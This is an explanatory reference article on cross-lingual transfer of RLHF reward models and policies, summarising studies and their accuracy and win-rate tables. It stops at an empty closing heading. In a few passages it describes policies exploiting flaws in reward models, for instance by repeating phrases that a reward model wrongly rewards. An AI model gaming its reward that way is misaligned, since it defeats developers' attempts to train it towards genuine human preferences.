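# Do reward models transfer to unseen languages better than the policies trained with them?

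## What are reward models and policies, and what does transfer to a new language mean?

A reward model gives an answer a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. A policy is the language model that writes the answers, and developers train it to write answers that score higher. Developers use both in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of building chat assistants.

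RLHF needs records of which answers people prefer, and most of those records are in English. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, describe high-quality preference data as virtually non-existent in many languages. It therefore matters whether training in one language improves performance in others. Early evidence suggested that it does for reward models. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that reward models trained only on English preferences picked the better answer in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese more often, on average, than reward models trained on translated data in each of those languages. Researchers still disagree about the common claim that policies, by contrast, improve only in English when trained on English preferences.

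### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Llama 3, for example, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). A model usually learns nearly all its Korean or Swahili at this stage. The pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large pretrained model completes a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006 with the right name, then continues with unrelated text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

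In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. The training raises the probability of those answers token by token and doesn't use a reward.

For the reward model, developers collect preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). They usually start from the SFT model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the whole answer into a single number. (That makes it an explicit reward model; an implicit one, the subject of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), takes its score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the answer's tokens.) The standard training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

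P(chosen preferred) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the chosen answer. The loss is 0.31. If people had preferred the other answer, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31, and training would push the scores towards the opposite order.

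Lambert points out that only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%. A reward model could score every Korean answer three points below its English translation and still rank the Korean answers perfectly. A drop in raw scores from one language to another is therefore not evidence that the model ranks answers less accurately.

In the last stage developers train the policy. The usual objective is

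average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human preference, and a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes.

### Whose answers does the policy learn from?

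Several methods optimize this objective, and the source of their training answers matters for transfer. Researchers call answers on-policy when the model being trained generates them.

In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This is useful for experiments on transfer because it involves no policy training, so any improvement over a single answer must come from the reward model's choice.

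Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. Another network estimates the expected reward at each token, and the update makes tokens more likely when the reward is higher than estimated. PPO also clips each update to limit how much a single step changes the policy.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) drops the extra network. The current policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and RLOO subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the others. Answers scoring 3, 2 and 1 therefore get +1.5, 0 and −1.5. *Back to Basics* (2024), which argued for this simpler approach in language models, reports that RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on every dataset and model tested.

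Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of answers from the current policy. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's clipping. Developers often pair GRPO with a verifiable reward, an automatic check of the final answer that replaces the learned reward model. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) used this setup with eight sampled answers per prompt.

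Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without sampling new answers. It makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, using the starting model as the reference. The update uses no separate reward model, though one may have labelled the pairs beforehand.

DPO can still use pairs of answers sampled from the policy before training. Hong and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Dang and colleagues instead took their pairs from two other models, Cohere's Command and Command R+. Their comparison of DPO with RLOO therefore changed both the algorithm and the source of the answers, which makes it harder to tell which one affects transfer.

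### Unseen at which stage?

Almost all the evidence concerns languages that are missing from the preference data but plentiful in pretraining. Dang and colleagues trained on English preferences and tested on 22 "unseen" languages, but their starting model, Aya 23, had covered all of them in both pretraining and SFT. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) expect a reward model to work in a new language as long as it understands that language, and they rely on multilingual pretraining for that understanding. Dobler and colleagues likewise call a test language unseen if it did not occur in their own reinforcement learning runs, regardless of earlier training.

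Models also understand some languages better than others. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a test of reward models in 23 languages, found that they do better in languages with more resources. Testing transfer to Spanish is therefore very different from testing transfer to Swahili, even if both languages are "unseen".

There is almost no evidence on languages absent from pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) is the closest study. It trained models to translate varieties of Romansh, then tested them on translation into five unrelated languages, including Kalamang (Papuan) and Dinka (Nilo-Saharan), with dictionary entries, parallel sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. On these five languages, reinforcement learning did better than SFT, and SFT did worse than the model it started from. But the languages were new only to that round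 of training. Two of the others, Wolof and Guarani, have text on the web, some of which could easily have been in the pretraining data.

### Three versions of the claim

"Reward models transfer and policies don't" can mean at least three things:

1. A policy trained on preferences in one language gains nothing in other languages.
2. A policy does gain in other languages, but it keeps a smaller part of its gain than a reward model does.
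3. Policy training needs prompts in the target language (the one in which people will use the model), while reward training does not need preference labels in it.

One well-measured gain in a language left out of training is enough to refute the claim that policies gain nothing there. The claim that policies keep less of their gains than reward models do is much harder to test, because it requires measuring both on a common scale, preferably with the same languages and starting model.

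The claim about prompts concerns what data to collect, and it could hold even if policies transferred rather well. The experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why it should be considered separately. They trained a reward model on one language (the source language) and used it to score answers in another (the target language). Where they also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, they used prompts in the target language, so only the reward model had to transfer. A good result from this set-up supports the claim about reward labels, but showing whether the policy needed target-language prompts would require a run without them.

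### Why the usual numbers do not compare

Researchers grade reward models by accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They usually grade policies by win rate, which is how often a judge (a person or a strong language model) prefers the trained model's answer to that of a comparison model. A 50% win rate means the judge preferred each model's answers equally often, so it isn't equivalent to 50% accuracy.

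Ties are one reason. Wu and colleagues asked their judges to choose between the aligned model and the SFT model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. Dang and colleagues allowed ties. After DPO on English alone, their policy won 42.9% of comparisons in the unseen languages, lost 40.9%, and tied the remaining 16% or so. That is a small gain, with wins exceeding losses by 2.0 points, even though the win rate is below 50%.

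Win rate also depends on the opponent. Before any preference training, Aya 23 won 62.1% of comparisons against Google's Gemma-1.1 and 69.0% against Mistral-7B, averaged over 23 languages. And nobody can say how many points of win rate equal four points of accuracy.

One way round this is to ask, for each kind of model separately, how much of the available improvement survives the change of language. Call this the share of gain kept:

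share of gain kept = (improvement in a language without training on it) / (improvement in that language when trained on it)

This is this reference's own yardstick, not an established measure. An invented example, with Swahili as the test language:

| | Before preference training | Trained on English | Trained on Swahili | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (accuracy) | 50% | 71% | 80% | 21/30 = 0.70 |
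| Policy (wins minus losses) | 0 | +6 | +15 | 6/15 = 0.40 |

In this made-up case, the reward model transfers better, but the raw figures of 71% and +6 don't show this. A share of 1 means that training on the other language did as well as training on Swahili, and a share above 1 means it did better.

The share is unstable when training on the target language itself brings little gain, because the denominator is then tiny. Poor target-language data also inflates the share by shrinking the denominator. Hong and colleagues machine-translated their target-language data, and translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text, may have held back the models trained on it, which did worse than those trained on English. Some studies have no denominator. For example, Dang and colleagues trained no separate policy for each language, so the nearest substitute is their policy trained on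 a mixture of all 23. Dobler and colleagues trained separately in 11 languages and report gains for every pairing of training and test language, so the share can be calculated directly.

### How a measure of transfer can mislead

Common measures of transfer can mislead even when we compare models of the same kind. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested twenty language models on three multilingual benchmarks and found that accuracy in the target languages rises almost linearly with accuracy in the source language. A model that improves in general will therefore look better at transfer even if its ability to transfer hasn't improved.

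Their remedy is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. They ask a model each question ten times in the source language and ten times in each target language, and record how often it answers correctly. Then they plot average success in the target languages against success in the source language and fit a line through the origin. The slope is the HAT score. If it is 0.8, a model that gets a question right half the time in the source language should get it right about 40% of the time in the target languages.

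Accuracy in the target languages can rise without better transfer. On a test of factual recall, OpenAI's GPT-OSS reached 18.0% in the target languages with the 20-billion-parameter model and 25.4% with the 120-billion-parameter one. The HAT score stayed near 0.82 for both, because the larger model also answered more questions correctly in the source language. The gap between source and target accuracy can also mislead, since it can widen even when transfer improves. On a multiple-choice test, it widened from 2.7 points for the smallest Gemma-3 model to 6.4 for the largest, while the HAT score rose from 0.58 to 0.77. To use invented figures, a model with 10% accuracy in English that keeps 0.6 of it in the target language has a gap of 4 points, while one with 60% that keeps 0.8 has a gap of 12.

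A third measure takes the questions a model got right in the source language and calculates the fraction it also got right in the target language. Chance can lower this score even when transfer is perfect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either language, it will repeat a correct answer in the other language only half the time. If success rates across questions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model with perfect transfer would score just 2/3.

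The HAT score also has drawbacks. It takes ten times the computation, its confidence intervals are wider (roughly 10 to 30%, against about 5% for the measure just described), and leaked test questions can inflate it, as they can any other score. It also measures what a finished model can do, whereas the dispute over reward models and policies is about what one round of training adds. Bajpai and colleagues accept the ordinary measures when source performance is held constant, as when comparing target languages within a single model. Experiments that change only the training language come fairly close to meeting that condition, provided researchers report how well the model performed in the test language before training.

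## How accurately do reward models judge in languages they were not trained on?

Reward models trained only on English usually judge well in other languages. They do better than reward models trained on translated data, but this lead almost disappears when the base model is larger.

### English preferences against translated ones

Hong and colleagues assembled about 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese with the machine translation model X-ALMA. They trained a separate reward model on each of the five language versions, starting from two small multilingual models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To test the reward models, they translated RewardBench, a widely used set of English preference pairs that covers chat, chat-hard (pairs that are harder to tell apart), safety, and reasoning (mathematics and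 programming).

In English, the English-trained Llama reward model picked the better answer 90.0% of the time. That is about as good as ArmoRM, an established 8B reward model trained on more than 550,000 examples, which scored 90.4%. For the other four languages, the table gives the lead of the English-trained models over the ones trained on the test language, in percentage points:

| Base model and test language | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
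|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Llama, Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Llama, Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Llama, Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |
| Qwen, Spanish | +2.0 | −0.2 | +3.5 | +5.4 | +2.6 |
| Qwen, Italian | +6.1 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Qwen, Korean | +2.3 | −1.6 | +4.5 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
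| Qwen, Chinese | −11.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +16.9 | +2.8 |

The Chinese averages are misleading because they weight each category equally, so English training's large lead in reasoning hides its deficit in chat. On Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama model was right 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the Chinese-trained one reached 68.7%. On Chinese reasoning, the English-trained model scored 79.3% and the Chinese-trained one 52.6%. Without the reasoning category, English training would be behind in Chinese by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen, but still ahead in the other three languages by 1.4 to 4.9 points.

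The share of gain kept puts these results on the scale from the previous section. A new reward model's scoring layer starts with random weights, so 50% is a reasonable starting accuracy. For Spanish with Llama, the share is (79.3 − 50) / (75.0 − 50) = 1.17. Hong and colleagues also ran the experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell below gives accuracy with English training, accuracy with training on the test language, and the share in brackets:

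| Test language | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.3 vs 75.0 (1.17) | 78.1 vs 75.5 (1.10) | 80.1 vs 81.0 (0.97) |
| Italian | 79.0 vs 73.0 (1.26) | 79.0 vs 75.8 (1.12) | 80.0 vs 79.1 (1.03) |
| Korean | 71.6 vs 67.3 (1.25) | 72.8 vs 68.5 (1.23) | 73.3 vs 72.7 (1.03) |
| Chinese | 70.2 vs 65.6 (1.29) | 72.2 vs 69.4 (1.14) | 70.7 vs 69.6 (1.06) |

The average lead of English training shrinks from 3.2 points with the 3B Qwen to 0.4 with the 7B model. English is also no longer the best training language for judging Chinese, where the 7B reward models trained on Spanish (73.2%), Korean and Italian all score higher.

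A reward model with a share above 1 can still lose accuracy outside English. The English-trained Llama model was 40 points above chance in English but only 20.2 in Chinese, so it lost about half its margin. Its share is high because the Chinese-trained model did even worse.

### Why translation may flatter English

Only the English data was original text, so the experiment is a weaker test than one using preferences collected from Korean or Chinese speakers.

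The translated data seems to have been poor. Of the five Llama reward models, the one trained on Chinese was the worst at judging Chinese. Of the five 3B Qwen models, the one trained on Korean was the worst at judging Korean. Both results would be odd if the translations had taught these models much about good answers in those languages.

The large gap in reasoning also suggests that translation errors affect the scores. Machine translators handle code badly, and *M-RewardBench* dropped some coding prompts from its translated test for this reason. A translator that rewrites part of a program can add a bug to the good answer or remove the bug that made the other answer worse. Hong and colleagues instead attribute the gap to English training generalising better across tasks. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

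The translated test also has problems. All twelve reward models trained on translated data scored higher on the original English test than on the test in their own training language. The Chinese-trained Llama model, for instance, scored 81.0% in English and 65.6% in Chinese. Part of this gap could exist because the base models are stronger in English. But GPT-4o scored 72.1% on Hong and colleagues' Chinese test and 79.8% on the Chinese part of *M-RewardBench*, which derives from the same English questions. In Spanish, its scores on the two tests differ by only 1.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies filter questions and average categories differently, but it suggests that translation degraded Hong and colleagues' Chinese test.

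Even a perfect translation would favour English in another way. Both answers began as English text, and the "better" one is whichever people preferred in English. Such a test mostly checks whether a reward model can follow an answer's content. It seldom includes choices a native speaker would care about, such as between a natural sentence and a stilted one, or between two forms of address.

### Does English training disturb the model less?

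Hong and colleagues propose that English training works well because it changes the base model's internal representations least. To measure this, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and took the final hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the passage at the model's last layer. They stacked the five lists into a matrix and computed its singular values, which describe how far the rows spread out in independent directions. Their measure is the share of the largest:

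f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

f is 1 if the model represents all five versions identically, because only one singular value is then above zero, and 0.2 if the five lists have equal length and lie at right angles to one another. The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the base model's value, while the Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards 1, so they had come to represent the languages more alike. The shift was larger in Llama, where reward models trained on translated data also trailed English by more.

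This is a correlation across a few models, and poor translations could cause both the shift and the low accuracy. Similar representations also may not be harmful. If a model represents a Korean answer and its English translation identically, a scoring rule learned in English should work equally well in Korean.

Hong and colleagues also argue that multilingual pretraining gives a model representations worth preserving. In Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, the vectors that stand for individual tokens have similar lengths in all five languages. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained mainly on English, the English vectors differ in length from the others. Reward models built on these two would have tested the argument directly, but Hong and colleagues report none.

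They checked whether the accuracy is useful in training. They translated 10,000 prompts into each of the four languages, had their reward models label answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained that model on the labels with DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. Labels from the English reward model raised the win rate by 9.5 points on average and by up to 11.8. Labels from the target-language reward models did about as well, with an advantage of at most 1.5 points. So the target-language reward models' lead of several points in accuracy didn't produce clearly better policies. Because the prompts and answers were in the target language, the test doesn't show whether a policy's own gains transfer.

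### How far accuracy falls outside English

*M-RewardBench* covers more languages and was translated more carefully. It has about 2,870 preference pairs in each of 23 languages, translated from RewardBench with Google Translate and then filtered and corrected by people. After the corrections, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original labels on 94 to 98% of a sample.

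How much accuracy drops from English to other languages depends mostly on the kind of judge. Generative judges, which are language models asked to pick the better answer, lost 3% on average and 6% at worst. Explicit and implicit reward models lost more than 8% on average, and the worst model of each type lost over 13%.

Averaged over the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points each in chat, chat-hard and safety, and by about 2 in reasoning. The drop in chat came almost entirely from the three models that weren't generative judges, which lost 20.8, 20.4 and 10.3 points. None of the seven generative judges lost more than 2.8. This fits the weak chat scores Hong and colleagues found in Chinese, and it matters for training because RLHF usually uses explicit reward models.

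Accuracy also varies much more between languages for some models than for others. GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. An explicit reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew, and another, Tülu 2.5 13B, scored 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi. A reward model can therefore have an acceptable average over 23 languages while scoring close to chance in one of them.

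Translation quality accounts for some of the measured drop in accuracy. When *M-RewardBench* replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, NLLB 3.3B, the same reward models' accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Studies that rely on weaker translation will therefore understate how well reward models judge.

One part of the benchmark uses no translated questions and instead asks models to choose between two human-rated translations of a sentence. For English to German, GPT-4o chose correctly 95% of the time when the ratings were far apart and 61% when they were close. The Llama 3.1 8B reward model scored 92% and 60%. A high score on translated RewardBench pairs evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can judge quality well in that language.

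### Newer reward models have narrowed the gap

These results date from 2024, and current models do much better. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model with a multilingual base model but entirely English preference training. It scored 88.2% across the 23 languages of *M-RewardBench*. In the original study, the best explicit reward model scored 76.2%, and the best judge of any kind, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 83.5%.

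Zhang and colleagues report separate figures for six western European languages, where Skywork scored between 90.2% and 91.3%. That implies an average of about 87.3% in the other 17, roughly 3.4 points lower. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model they used as a judge, scored 90.8% overall and did less than a point worse in the other 17 languages than in those six. The questions come from a public benchmark that developers have used since 2024, so familiarity with them may explain some of the progress.

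As base models improve, though, it gets harder to say how much of this accuracy comes from preference training. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, trained reward models that write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. They used 100,000 examples in 72 languages and compared the results with R3, an earlier family trained only on English. Both families start from the same Qwen3 models, which can act as judges without any further training. Accuracy on *M-RewardBench* was:

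| Size of Qwen3 model | No judge training | English only (R3) | 72 languages (mR3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 84.5% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| 8B | 86.6% | 85.9% | 88.4% |
| 14B | 88.5% | 88.1% | 89.2% |

English-only training did not improve accuracy in the other languages. Its share of gain kept, measured from the untrained model, is about zero at 4B and negative at 8B and 14B. At 4B and 8B, R3 didn't improve on the original English test either, so there was no gain to transfer. The 14B model gained 1.3 points in English but lost 0.4 in the other languages.

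The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the R3 models had at most 14,000 training examples and the content of the training data also differed. Two 49B reward models from Nvidia's Nemotron family are more closely matched. The English version scored 88.3% and the multilingual version 89.0%.

Measuring the shares above from 50% made sense for Hong and colleagues' models, which started with a random scoring layer. It may be misleading for a modern judge that scores 88% in 23 languages, because its base model could account for nearly all of that accuracy.

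### A case where training on the test language wins

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, found that English was a poor substitute for training on the test language. They trained three 8B models to grade answers from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, using 100,000 English examples or translations of them into Spanish or Basque. The test was RECON, a set of 500 graded answers. Professional translators corrected its Spanish and Basque versions. The table shows the correlation between the judges' grades and the correct ones, averaged over the three models, where 1 is perfect:

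| Training language | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Training in any language was better than no training. Among judges trained on a single language, the one trained on the test language always did best. Training on English achieved 0.64 of the available gain in Spanish and 0.44 in Basque. Training on Basque achieved 0.95 of the gain in Spanish, so English was the weaker source for Spanish. Training on all three languages gave the best results in Spanish and Basque, but it used three times as much data.

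Several differences from Hong and colleagues' experiment could explain the reversal. These judges wrote out grades, whereas Hong and colleagues' models compared pairs through a scoring layer. The translations came from 70B models, including one specialised in Basque, and may have been better. The same models drafted the translated test, so training on their Spanish or Basque could have made the judges familiar with the translation models' phrasing. Whatever the cause, the result counts against a general rule that English preferences are the best to train on.

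The base model's knowledge of the language mattered more than the language of the grading examples. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, reached a correlation of 0.760 on the Basque test after training on English examples, while the ordinary Llama model reached 0.717 after training on Basque examples. For a language that the base model knows poorly, improving the base model may therefore be more useful than translating preference data.

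A change of task reduced the judges' accuracy more than a change of language did. Zubiaga and colleagues also tested their judges on FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers graded by people. Training on all three languages lowered the 70B Latxa model's correlation on FLASK from 0.594 to 0.440 in English and from 0.424 to 0.336 in Basque. The same training had raised its correlation in both languages on RECON, which was built much like the training data. The 8B version did improve on FLASK, but only to 0.393 in English and 0.308 in Basque.

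### Languages left out of reward training altogether

Anugraha and colleagues evaluated the explanations that mR3, a reward model trained on several languages, gives for its judgments. Native speakers of 12 languages, some of them low-resource languages absent from mR3's training, rated the reasoning that the judges wrote in those languages. The 14B mR3 model averaged 2.67 out of 3 for logic, compared with 2.05 for the Qwen3 model it started from. This is encouraging, but the ratings measure the quality of explanations, and a judge can give a sensible explanation and still choose the wrong answer.

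*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) reports that code reward models transfer strongly between programming languages when the training preferences are diverse. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on more than 350,000 preference pairs, covering criteria such as correctness, speed and security. This is only weak evidence about human languages such as Thai or Swahili, because programming languages share much of their logic and many of their conventions.

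Mathematics provides a more direct test. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. They trained some on English alone and others on seven languages, using the translation model NLLB to produce the non-English data. They tested the reward models with best-of-n, in which a second model wrote 64 solutions to each problem and the reward model picked the one with the highest average step score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a translated mathematics test, averaged over Bengali, Japanese, Telugu and Thai, none of which were in the reward training data. Majority vote takes the most common final answer, without a reward model.

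| Model writing the solutions | Single answer | Majority vote | English-only reward model | Seven-language reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 24.7 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-math | 18.1 | 25.9 | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15.7 | 37.4 | 41.9 | 43.7 |

The English-only reward model beat majority voting by 4.5 to 10.4 points in languages absent from its reward training. Adding six languages to the reward training helped little, except with DeepSeekMath. In a separate experiment, when Wang and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed, average performance stopped improving after five languages.

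In the six languages other than English, a reward model trained only on English did about as well as one trained only on the test language. For the three solution writers, the English-only model averaged 42.1 against 41.4, 42.7 against 42.4, and 53.7 against 53.8. Similarity between languages didn't predict transfer. Of the reward models trained on a single language, the Russian one was the best for French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai.

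Even in Swahili, the lowest-resource language in the training set, reward models trained on English and on Swahili scored within 0.2 points of each other with all three of the models that wrote the solutions. But only 25 to 29% of the Swahili problems ended with a correct answer, compared with 49 to 63% in English. A reward model can't pick a correct solution if none of the 64 is correct, so the solution-writing models' weak Swahili may hide differences between the reward models.

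## Can a reward model from one language train a policy in another?

A reward model trained in one language can train a policy in another, at least in languages that the base model knows well. On average, it improves the policy about as much as a reward model trained on ratings in the policy's own language.

In most of these experiments, though, only the reward model has to work in a new language, because the policy trains on prompts in the test language. Success means that developers can do without preference labels in that language, but they may still need prompts in it.

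### Borrowed reward models in six languages

Wu and colleagues ran the first experiment on this question in 2024. Their main task was summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, using the 3.7B model mT5-XL. In each language, they first trained the model to imitate existing summaries (SFT), then trained a reward model on Seahorse, a dataset in which people marked individual summaries as good or bad. They used each of the six reward models to improve the SFT model in each of the six languages, giving 36 combinations, 30 of which used a reward model from a different language.

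They tried both best-of-n, with 64 summaries per document, and PPO. Judges compared the results with the SFT model's summaries, so 50% means no improvement. Two language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, judged all six languages. People judged only English and Spanish, on 100 documents per combination for best-of-n and 250 for PPO. The table gives average win rates:

| Method and judge | Native reward model | Foreign reward model | Share of gain kept |
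|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, PaLM-2-L | 58.7% | 58.8% | 1.01 |
| Best-of-n, GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 0.98 |
| PPO, GPT-4 | 59.0% | 58.4% | 0.93 |
| Best-of-n, people | 65.0% | 61.2% | 0.75 |
| PPO, people | 62.1% | 63.5% | 1.12 |

Although the win rates are for policies, these shares describe the reward model's transfer because the policy worked in the test language in both columns. The two human shares are imprecise because, with 100 documents, the margin of error for a single combination is about 10 points either way.

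Despite the averages, four of the 30 foreign combinations made the summaries worse according to PaLM-2-L. All four used the Russian or Vietnamese reward model to train a policy in German or English. In English, the five foreign reward models averaged 49.9%, which is no improvement, while the English one reached 55.5%. GPT-4 gave the foreign reward models a higher average in English, 53.1%, compared with 56.6% for the English one.

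The English reward model did best, beating the native reward model in all five other languages and averaging 64.7% against 59.3%. It also had the most training data, about 14,000 rated summaries compared with 7,700 to 8,700 for the others. But extra data can't fully explain why foreign reward models did well. In those same five languages, the non-English foreign reward models averaged 59.6%, slightly above the native ones, with about the same amount of data.

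Wu and colleagues also tested dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, using preference pairs from OpenAssistant and a small model, PaLM-2-XXS. With best-of-n, all six pairings of a reward model with a different target language improved on the SFT model, with win rates from 53.4% to 65.0%. In Russian, the English reward model achieved a higher win rate than the native one (59.6% against 52.5%), but it had eight times as many training pairs, and the Russian test had only 99 conversations. PPO barely improved on the SFT model even with native reward models, with win rates from 51.1% to 53.1%. The evidence on reinforcement learning therefore comes almost entirely from summarisation.

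Developers could instead translate the ratings into the target language and train a reward model on the translations. In summarisation this did slightly worse, with an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for reward models trained on the original foreign-language ratings. It also takes more work, since each pair of source and target languages needs its own reward model. Hong and colleagues later found a similar disadvantage for translated data when they measured accuracy.

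All of these policies had learned to summarise from examples in the target language. When Wu and colleagues replaced those examples with translations from English, the results were much less reliable. With the English reward model, the best-of-n win rate in Turkish fell from 67.2% to 47.1%. PPO held up better in most languages, reaching 59.6% in Turkish and 57.0% in Spanish, but in German it fell to 28.8%. Poor translation was part of the problem, but the English examples also came from different sources, so a policy trained on them learned a different style of summary.

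### Why might a foreign reward model do better?

Wu and colleagues suggest that a native reward model has flaws that a policy in the same language can exploit. For example, if the good Spanish summaries in the training data happen to contain a certain phrase, the Spanish reward model may learn to reward the phrase itself, and a Spanish policy can then raise its score by repeating it. A German reward model may have a similar flaw, but it would involve German words that a Spanish policy almost never writes.

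To look for such flaws, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from the words in a summary, ignoring word order (a bag-of-words model). The words explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored summaries in its own language, and 63% when it scored summaries in another. The difference is in the expected direction but very small. Words can also predict scores for good reasons, since a summary that covers the right topic will use the right words.

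The weaker results from translated ratings also fit the explanation, because a reward model trained on Spanish translations could pick up Spanish flaws. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors could produce the same result.

They also point out that foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the native reward model is the judge. In best-of-n, the native reward model picks whichever of the 64 summaries it scores highest, so a foreign reward model choosing from the same 64 can't do better by that measure. The best-of-n result is therefore not evidence of flaws.

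The results may not need a special explanation. If the language of the ratings made no difference, the native reward model would come first in about one language out of six by chance. With best-of-n and PaLM-2-L as judge, it came first in one, English. When transfer is nearly complete and reward models vary in quality for reasons other than language, some foreign reward models will beat native ones.

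### Does accuracy predict how useful a reward model will be?

These reward models were not very accurate. On the summarisation ratings, native ones were right 70.2% of the time on average and foreign ones 66.7%, compared with 59.1% for always guessing the more common rating. In dialogue, several of the reward models did worse than a rule that picked the answer by its length. But two people agreed on a summary's rating only 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish, so no reward model could have scored close to 100%.

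Foreign reward models kept 0.68 of the native ones' gain in accuracy over guessing, but all of their gain in best-of-n win rate. The accuracy test may penalise errors that don't matter for choosing between answers. For instance, a reward model that scored all German summaries slightly too low would mislabel some good ones in this dataset, but best-of-n would still pick the same summary.

A reward model's accuracy in the target language barely predicted how good the resulting summaries were. The clearest example is the English reward model in German. It was the least accurate of the six on German ratings, at 62.2%, yet the policy trained with it wrote the best German summaries, with a win rate of 56.4%. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by reward model accuracy and by win rate, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for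 identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.1, which means that the more accurate of two reward models led to better summaries about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The number of ratings in a language, the amount of pretraining text in it, and linguistic similarity didn't predict the ranking of source languages either. But at least for best-of-n, a source language that worked well for some target languages usually worked well for others.

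Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, found a similarly weak link with more recent models. They used GRPO to train a separate 8B Llama policy with each of 17 reward models, then tested the policies on regional and cultural knowledge. The reward models' accuracy on *M-RewardBench* explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on a new benchmark of culturally specific answers explained more than 60%. So a reward model's accuracy can help predict a policy's results, but only if the benchmark tests something close to what the policy will have to do.

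A lead of a few points in accuracy, like those in the previous section, therefore doesn't reliably mean a better policy.

### Newer models and more languages

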